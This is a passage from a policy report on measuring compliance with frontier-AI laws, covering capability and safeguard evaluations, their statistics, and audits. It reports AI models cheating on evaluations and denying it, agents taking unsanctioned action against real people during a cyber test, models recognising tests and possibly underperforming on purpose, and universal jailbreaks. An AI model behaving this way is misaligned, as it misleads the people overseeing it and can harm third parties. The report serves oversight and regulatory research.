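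*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) attempts this kind of breakdown for the whole high-risk part of the Act. It groups the requirements under eleven headings, splits each into smaller parts and matches the parts with checks. A check is called a "control" if it looks at an organisation's procedures and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves. But some of the tests also look at procedure. In the one for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor checks whether such testing takes place, not how many attacks succeed. In another, the assessor checks whether a model's confidence scores match its performance "appropriately". The paper presents its breakdown as one possible reading of the law. It is a helpful list of where to look, but it mostly does not set the thresholds for passing.

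### What the EU Code of Practice adds

For general-purpose models, the Code is the most complete attempt so far to fill in these steps. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework, then goes through a fixed cycle at least once before release. It identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Every signatory must consider cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

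For these named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and attackers may defeat the safeguards. These requirements rule out a framework that only promises to take cyberattacks seriously. But a developer could still set its top tier at a model that can shut down a national power grid unaided, and nearly every model would pass. The AI Office could reject the justification for such a tier, but the Code contains no figure to use instead.

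METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a template with example wording for these frameworks. Its unacceptable tier for cyber offence describes a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of a certain sophistication, and METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this wording. A developer that copied it unchanged would probably miss a model that is dangerous mainly because of the advice it gives people. METR (2025) updated the template that November to reflect the final Code and SB 53, and added that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A developer could therefore take most of its framework from a respected source without anyone vouching for the result.

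Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, because the AI Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards. The Code's objectives state that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office can therefore accept that a signatory completed every step in the Code and still conclude that it did too little about cyberattacks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. It also considers the safety chapter's minimum standard far above industry practice at the time. The degree of legal certainty is debatable, because the Code often relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". As the state of the art advances, a test that satisfied the Code when it came out in July 2025 may fall short in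 December 2026 without any change to the text.

The Code requires the developer to assess, at least once a year after release, whether it followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough for the risks. This is more than the US state laws require, but the developer conducts both reviews itself. Outside evaluators must test the model before release unless the developer searches for them early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

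Models released before August 2025 are also outside these checks for now. Developers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Holding developers to their own frameworks

The US state laws leave most of the steps to the developer, which chooses the claims, indicators, procedures and thresholds in its own safety framework. In California, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version of the California bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, which might have given testers a common starting point. Legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly analysis. Politics may explain much of this restraint. *Toward a Federal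 Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the most burdensome state proposals for frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside specialists will spend at least 20 working days testing whether each new model can support a cyberattack, and that it will add safeguards if the model completes more than three of ten listed tasks. An investigator can ask for the contract, the dates, the logs and the scores. Whether the company kept each promise is a yes-or-no question, and answering it takes little technical skill. But the law gives the investigator no basis for objecting that 20 days was too short or that the ten tasks were too hard.

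This can reward vague promises. Suppose a second company's framework commits it only to "rigorous testing appropriate to the risk". If the first company's specialists leave after 19 days, it has broken its framework, while the second company could stop after two days and argue that it kept its word. The first company has more legal exposure despite doing far more testing, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording next year. Publishing the frameworks discourages this somewhat because customers and journalists can compare them, but few people read them, so embarrassment is a weak penalty.

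Critics disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. It also says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is right about the state laws but too sweeping for the EU, where Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, although nobody has defined how much mitigation is enough.

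SB 53 requires a developer to carry out what it discloses. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which scored the law against ten principles of AI governance, therefore undersells it by concluding that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". In his American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey says one strength of compulsory transparency is that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A company that could once quietly drop a voluntary promise must now publish the change and a justification. But the law doesn't help if the promise was weak to begin with. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, but this is only a proposal.

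### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the logic. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the developers' claims, and what they learn informs later and perhaps stricter rules.

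On this view, letting developers choose their own thresholds is a way to find out which thresholds make sense. That defence is reasonable for the first few years, provided that the verification happens. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it doesn't set up any routine examination of models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

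They also list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. More detail makes a framework easier to check and to compare with others. But a framework that lists every test question will be out of date by the next model, and the developer must publish a new version with a justification for each material change. Publishing the details of a safeguard can also help people get around it.

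These drawbacks come mostly from technical detail, which a checker doesn't need the framework to include. A framework could leave the test questions to an internal protocol and still state what triggers a test, who runs it, what result stops a release and who can override that decision. A good working standard is that two people reading the framework separately should agree on whether the company did what it promised. To meet it, a company could replace "We will test for cyber risks where appropriate" with "We will repeat the cyber tests before every release and every six months afterwards." If even that detail is sensitive, SB 53 lets the developer redact it from the published version, as long as the developer describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years.

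### Safety cases

A developer could also make a safety case for its model instead of only reporting that the model met a threshold. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already use them.

For the cyberattack duty, the top-level claim might be that releasing the model will not significantly raise the risk of a serious attack. The developer could support this by showing either that the model isn't capable enough to help attackers much or that its safeguards keep them from using the capability. If it relies on safeguards, it would need evidence that skilled testers could not defeat them, that monitoring catches people who do, and that a thief could not copy the model and remove its safeguards. A reviewer can then look for the weakest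 step. For instance, if the developer's protection against theft is poor, the safeguards argument fails even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

None of the four laws requires a safety case by that name, but the Code requires something close to one. Before release, the developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful for enforcement. For example, a developer might state that its justification assumes nobody outside the company can retrain the model. If it later sells retraining as a service, the AI Office can show that the justification no longer holds without determining how dangerous the model is.

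Safety cases have weaknesses as a compliance tool. The developer writes the argument and picks the evidence, so the document may be written mainly to persuade. Reviewers need roughly as much expertise as the people who wrote it, so safety cases suit a specialist office better than a state emergency agency. Two good reviewers may also disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. But a safety case does make the developer explain why it chose its threshold, which a safety framework can leave out.

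### Does the lack of benchmarks make compliance unmeasurable?

A more radical objection is that no procedure will help because nobody can measure compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) collects several versions of this objection. Some critics argue that compliance with the EU AI Act will be difficult or impossible to measure because researchers have no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system produced its output). Others consider it "impossible to demonstrate compliance with a given regulatory specification" for language models in particular.

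The objection is much stronger for some duties than for others.

| Duty | What a checker can establish now | What has no agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or transparency report | Whether it exists and covers the listed topics | How much detail is enough |
| Follow the framework | Whether the promised steps took place | Whether a vague promise was kept |
| Report serious incidents | Whether a report on a known incident arrived on time | Which borderline events count |
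| Evaluate the model | Who tested what and when, and whether the logs support the reported result | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Protect the model from theft | Whether specific protections are in place | Whether they would stop a determined attacker |
| Reduce the risk of cyberattacks | Whether safeguards exist and withstand known ways of defeating them | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
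| Avoid unfair bias (mainly high-risk systems) | The difference between groups on a chosen measure | Which measure to use and how large a difference is too large |
| Make a system understandable (mainly high-risk systems) | Whether users receive the required information | Whether an explanation reflects how the system really works |

Bias and interpretability, the critics' main examples, matter most for high-risk systems such as hiring software. They have little to do with the state frontier laws, which are about catastrophic harm. Bias is partly measurable, since a tester can easily count how often a hiring system rejects men and women. But a system can do well on one reasonable measure of fairness and badly on another, and there is no agreement on which measure counts. Interpretability is harder to test, because researchers often can't confirm that an explanation of a model's behaviour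 is true.

The duty to protect a model from theft is easier to check than its legal wording suggests. Article 55 requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the text by Samwald and colleagues names specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review of who has access to unreleased models at least every six months. A developer may replace them with alternatives that achieve the same objective. An auditor can confirm most of the named measures in an ordinary security review, partly because companies were protecting valuable data long before frontier models existed. This suggests that some duties are unmeasurable today only because they are new, and that with experience, parts of them will become checklists.

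The usual reply to the objection is that a checker can still verify process duties when results can't be verified, and the table mostly supports this. A checker can establish whether a developer ran its tests, recorded the results and acted on them. Buscemi and colleagues likewise treat controls on procedures as a source of accountability alongside tests. But a developer can follow every step of a good process and still release a dangerous model, because its tests missed something or its threshold was too high. Process checks are much better at catching carelessness and dishonesty than honest misjudgement. They are also only as useful as the process that the law or framework prescribes.

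### Automated compliance checking

If much of the work is comparing records with requirements, software could do some of it. Marino and Lane argue that software will have to do so, because AI systems change so quickly that a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They also cite an estimate that compliance with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's cost.

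Their paper describes a design rather than a working tool. A program called the Inspector would take in up-to-date information about an AI system, including its data, documentation and logs, and identify which legal provision the system violates and where. A second program, the Mechanic, would try to fix the violation, for example by removing faulty training data or retraining the model. The Inspector would then check the system again, and the cycle would repeat until it found no violations. An auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer kept control of the Mechanic. This would provide an outside check without exposing the most sensitive parts of the system.

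For the cyberattack duty, an Inspector could check every hour that the model in use is the version the testers examined and that misuse monitoring is on. Even these checks require information that the developer can't fake, and Marino and Lane describe such remote verification as an open problem. Existing tools also cover less than the blueprint. Some read documents and logs, others run tests on models or datasets, and nobody has yet combined the two to examine a whole system.

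The lack of an agreed threshold is a harder problem. To test an Inspector, Marino and Lane propose collecting snapshots of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, labelled by human experts. This works only if the experts agree on the labels. Marino and Lane concede that true grey areas in compliance would jeopardise the "value and viability" of their approach, and they ask how a program could measure something that researchers can't yet measure by any method. They consider a false finding of compliance worse than a false finding of violation, because it leaves a violation unrepaired. The Mechanic could make false findings of compliance more common. If it adjusts a model until the Inspector passes it, and the Inspector's test is a poor measure of the legal duty, the model will get better at the test without necessarily becoming safer.

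## Measuring capabilities and safeguards

Checks on the harder duties usually depend on a test result, such as "the model completed 55 of 100 attack tasks" or "the safeguard blocked every harmful request". The regulator then has to decide what it can infer from that result. An evaluation can measure the wrong thing, produce different results when different people run it, or go out of date.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. Safeguard evaluations measure how well refusals, monitoring and other protections resist attempts to bypass them.

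### Does the test track the danger?

A test is valid if its score tracks what the tester cares about. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, distinguishes between construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it claims to measure, and external validity, which is whether the result carries over to real conditions. A multiple-choice quiz on network security might measure knowledge well and still be a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have external validity, but many tests were not designed with this in mind. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference papers on benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities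 they are supposed to measure can lead to poorly grounded policy.

A recent result from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much test conditions matter. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's previous ranges and no planted way in, so the models found routes that its designers had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and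 the model's cyber safeguards were off.

A regulator can infer that the underlying model can break into a fairly well-secured network if nobody responds, but not that a customer could do this with the public version or that the model would beat an alert security team. Repeating the test doesn't remove these limits. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate is above about 78 percent, but only on this one network.

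AISI could make its ranges more realistic by adding defenders and internet access, but more realistic tests of dangerous abilities are also riskier. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to cut internet access unless the test needs it. Regulators should therefore expect the most dangerous abilities to be tested in somewhat artificial environments.

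A model can also get a high score by cheating, or taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or the task was never meant to allow. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so testers have to read the transcripts, the full records of what a model did. A regulator that receives only a score cannot rule out that cheating inflated it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its figures.

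### Did the testers draw out the full ability?

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving the instructions, adding tools or allowing more time. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless has little reason to try hard. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without a description of the elicitation, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

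The amount of computation a model may use during a test can change the result considerably. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They measured the budget in tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. Each model made five separate runs at every task in each of two conditions. It could submit new answers in both, but only in one was it told whether each answer was right.

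| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
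| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. Still, a regulator can't take a low-budget score and add a standard allowance for what the testers missed, because the effect of a larger budget depends on the test. A budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference on HealthBench, while a tenfold increase made a large difference on FrontierMath.

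Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points with feedback on whether the answers were right, and by 9 points without it. The more relevant figure depends on the threat, since a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, whereas someone following a model's laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

Testing a model with a small token budget can miss most of its ability on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer's framework required extra safeguards at eight hours, the same model would be below the threshold with the smaller budget and well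 above it with the larger one.

In a related set of short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound on ability. It now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget that gives a useful answer. A regulator could likewise ask developers for a curve of scores against budget instead of a single score.

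Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the model does well on particular questions, the score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The International Network recommends using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for these adjustments and keeping the rest unseen for the final measurement. This is sound practice, but it leaves few questions for that measurement. A set of 100 questions might leave only 25, and a score of around 55 percent on those would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

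### Would another team get the same number?

Even the full 100 tasks may not be enough. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model can solve half of all attack tasks of a certain kind, and the model solves 55 of the 100 in the test. The standard error of that score is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 45 to 65 percent. The 50 percent threshold falls inside that interval, so the test doesn't establish which side of the threshold the model is on. A developer required to prove that the model is below the threshold would fail, and so would an authority required to prove that it is above. With 400 tasks and the same score, the interval would run from just over 50 to 60 percent, which is barely enough to show that the model is above the threshold. Quadrupling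 the number of tasks is expensive because each realistic attack task can take specialists a long time to build.

This calculation treats the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger pool, but the developer's promise might refer only to these particular tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's measurement agency, NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". If the model solved the same 55 tasks every time, its benchmark accuracy would be 55 percent with no real doubt, and it would have crossed a threshold defined by that set. Its generalized accuracy would be as uncertain as before. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A framework that gives a percentage without specifying which measure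 it refers to leaves room for a later dispute.

Scores also depend on how testers count success. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, testers usually report the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in a given number of tries. Since more tries make a success more likely, two teams that allow different numbers of tries can report different scores for the same model.

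Judgement calls can change a result by far more than sampling error. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR worked out the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
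|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The runs were the same in all three cases. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was probably sensible, but a court or a regulator would have to assess it as expert opinion.

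Other differences between teams are harder to see. The company hosting a model may run a compressed version that performs worse. An AI model used to grade the answers will make mistakes. The format of the questions may matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how measured safety changes with answer format and with scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. It predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge a model's dangerous knowledge, although the experiments used stand-ins for that knowledge.

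A regulator could reduce these differences by making everyone use the same instructions and settings. But instructions that suit one model may lower another's performance, so strict standardisation makes scores easier to repeat but can make them less accurate measures of full ability. The International Network proposes keeping the scoring identical and choosing the other test conditions according to the purpose of the test. It also wants evaluators to record the model version, the hosting company, every setting and the full logs. With those records, a second team that gets a different score can at least find out why.

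### Testing a safeguard

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and its safeguard blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million attempts.

After a test without failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software can send that many requests, but human specialists can't, even though they are better at inventing new attacks.

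The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the tester's, but attackers look for methods that work and then share them. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A safeguard that passed 300 trials might fail almost every time against someone who has one. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that protection also varied substantially between developers and types of misuse. A good result on biological weapons therefore isn't evidence that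 a model's safeguards against cyberattacks work.

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a more useful measure than the number of requests it blocks. If six specialists find no general bypass in 400 hours, a regulator can compare that effort with what a criminal group could manage, which a count of 300 blocked requests doesn't allow. The result depends heavily on who the specialists were, though, and another team might have succeeded in a day.

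Testing refusals alone can also make protection look weaker than it is. If refusals fail 1 percent of the time but monitoring suspends an account after 20 harmful requests, an attacker has about an 18 percent chance per account of at least one success before suspension. Whether this is acceptable depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts and on how much harm a single success allows, since one convincing scam email does much less damage than a complete set of instructions for a weapon.

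### How long a result lasts

AISI began building harder cyber ranges after a model first completed The Last Ones, its simulation of a weakly defended network, in April 2026. By December, two models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

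A test is "saturated" when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. It can still show that a new model has an ability, but not how far that ability extends beyond the test. METR's software tasks have a similar problem. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so estimates in that range depend on very few observations.

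New tests may soon become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and models would be able to pass a test with tasks twice as long as the best of them can now complete in less than five months.

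A test also loses value if its questions were in a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce memorised answers. The usual defence is to keep the questions private. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme, which developers join voluntarily, tests models on unseen data, Defense One (2026) reports. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help much with frontier-model rules at first. Keeping questions private also creates a problem for regulators, because outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

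Even if the test stays sound, the product may change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds, much as the EU Code requires for a developer's own justification, and lapse when any condition is no longer met. This is more useful than a fixed expiry date, because a model left unchanged for a year may be safer to rely on than one updated yesterday.

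### When the model recognises the test

Some recent models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested more often than an earlier model. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests. Counting such comments is a crude measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network describes measuring unstated awareness as an open research problem.

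A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a passing result more than a failing one. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises might behave differently with real users, but dangerous behaviour in the test still counts as a finding. The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it obeys its developer's restrictions. It can also affect capability tests if a model deliberately does badly, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this. Until such methods are reliable, a regulator should treat good behaviour in a test as one piece of evidence and also look at records of what the model does in ordinary use.

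### What government institutes measure and publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas it tests as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The trends report combines the results to show how the field is moving, so a regulator can't use it to judge a particular developer. AISI also publishes findings on named models, which in 2026 were mostly about cyberattacks. It has published many methods papers, as well as free software for running evaluations and reading transcripts. Much of its access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

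The American counterpart is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has recently published assessments of models including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so a tester doesn't need the developer's cooperation. CAISI also writes guidance on running evaluations and analysing the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft for public comment in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

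The guidance is most developed for the simplest tests. The International Network's guide covers automated capability tests, which are graded by software. It leaves out safeguard testing, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, though it refers readers to other documents for some of these. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results. The network reasonably chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. But the frontier laws are mostly about severe misuse and loss of control, and the omitted tests are more relevant to those risks.

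AISI and CAISI can help the authorities that enforce the four laws, though neither enforces them itself or declares in its reports that a model complies. If AISI finds that a model can break into a secured network and the developer reported that it can't, the authority has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

### What a result can support

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Most likely error |
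|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | Success in a realistic task, with a transcript that reviewers have checked for cheating | The test was easier than the real thing |
| The model lacks the capability | Failure despite strong elicitation, with scores that have stopped rising | The testers missed an ability, or the model held back |
| One model is more capable than another | The same tasks and scoring, several budgets, and a gap larger than the statistical error | The setup suited one model better |
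| A safeguard is strong enough | Long attacks by skilled testers, plus enough trials to limit the failure rate | Attackers find a method the testers missed |

Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A single genuine success proves that the model can do the task, although finding out how often takes more runs. Developers can't prove absence the same way, yet they usually need to show it if they want to release a model without extra safeguards. The most convincing evidence is failure by a wide margin. If a model with good tools and a large budget can't complete even the easy early steps of an attack, the regulator can tolerate a lot of measurement error. If it completes all but the last few steps, a slightly better setup might let it finish, and the regulator should probably treat the capability as present.

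Comparisons between two models are often easier to defend than absolute scores, because a flaw in the test may affect both models about equally. Comparisons suit rules such as the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the budget is large, so a comparison at a small budget can make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. Even an accurate comparison can show that a new model is acceptable only if its predecessor was.

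A tester can certify that a particular version of a safeguard, on a particular date, withstood a described set of attacks by people with stated skills and time, and can give an upper limit for its failure rate against those attacks. No test can certify a safeguard against every future attacker. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the regulator will need the details of what was tested, which a certificate that only labels the safeguard "safe" would omit.

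## Obtaining evidence: documents, model access and audits

Regulators need evidence to judge whether developers are complying with the rules, and developers hold most of it. Some is on their websites, and the rest is in internal records, in what staff remember and in the models themselves. Outsiders can see the unpublished evidence only if the developer cooperates or the law compels it to.

### Six kinds of evidence

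The company in the earlier example promised in its framework to give outside specialists 20 working days for cyberattack testing, and to add extra safeguards if the model completes more than three of ten tasks. The table lists the evidence a checker could use to see whether the company kept these promises, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Evidence | Main cost or risk | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
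|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Almost none | Whether the company published what the law requires | Whether the reports are true |
| Documents on request | Staff time, some trade secrets | Whether the specialists tested for 20 days, what they found and who approved the release | Whether the company held something back |
| Interviews | Staff time | Whether staff follow the written procedure | Anything staff don't know or won't admit |
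| Queries to the model | Computing, some risk of misuse | Whether the public version refuses harmful requests | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Versions without safeguards | Serious harm if someone misuses them | Whether the model completes more than three tasks | Whether the company has other models it didn't mention |
| Weights and internal logs | Theft of the company's most valuable asset | Whether the declared training computation is right and whether there were undeclared training runs | Deception that includes falsified logs |

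Published reports sometimes expose a breach by themselves. If the company writes that outside testing began on 1 June and that it released the model on 15 June, the specialists can't have had the required 20 working days before release.

The checker will usually need the contract, the invoices and the specialists' logs. But when the checker requests documents, the company chooses what to hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples of logs and comparing public documents with private ones. Records that staff made at the time are better evidence than a memo they wrote to answer the request.

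Interviews show how a company makes decisions in practice. A company's framework may let the head of safety block a release, but that person might tell an investigator that the launch date was fixed before the test results arrived. The investigator would then know which emails to ask for, though the interview alone wouldn't prove a breach.

Anyone can query a released model, although a tester who sends thousands of harmful requests may lose their account unless the developer has agreed to the testing. With the developer's help, an auditor can also compare statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that customers are using the version that specialists tested. An auditor can't learn from queries how well the company protects the model's weights (its parameters). Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can run a well-secured public service while leaving its training systems exposed.

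To check what the model can do, the auditor needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The auditor can also repeat some of the company's own tests and see whether the results match. An auditor who has the weights can retrain the model to draw out more of its ability, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditor can also use logs of the company's chip use to detect undeclared training runs.

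More revealing evidence isn't always more useful. For example, an invoice can show that specialists worked for 20 days, which a model's weights can't show. A sensible checker therefore starts with the claim and asks for the least intrusive evidence that would settle it. This also gives the developer less reason to refuse.

### What an auditor can conclude

An audit combines several of these kinds of evidence into a written opinion, and readers need to know how much evidence it is based on. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

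| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with some filters off; a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
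| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Versions without safeguards, sample logs, decision records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; undeclared training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | There were no undeclared training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
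| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips and unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At level 1 they take most of its statements at face value, while at level 2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

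In the cyberattack example, a level 1 auditor might read the specialists' report and run a short test of its own. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the specialists' tests, interview the people who approved the release and check that the tested model is the one on sale. Neither would be likely to discover a more capable model that the company used internally and never showed to the specialists. A level 3 auditor probably would, because the chip records would show more computation than the declared models required.

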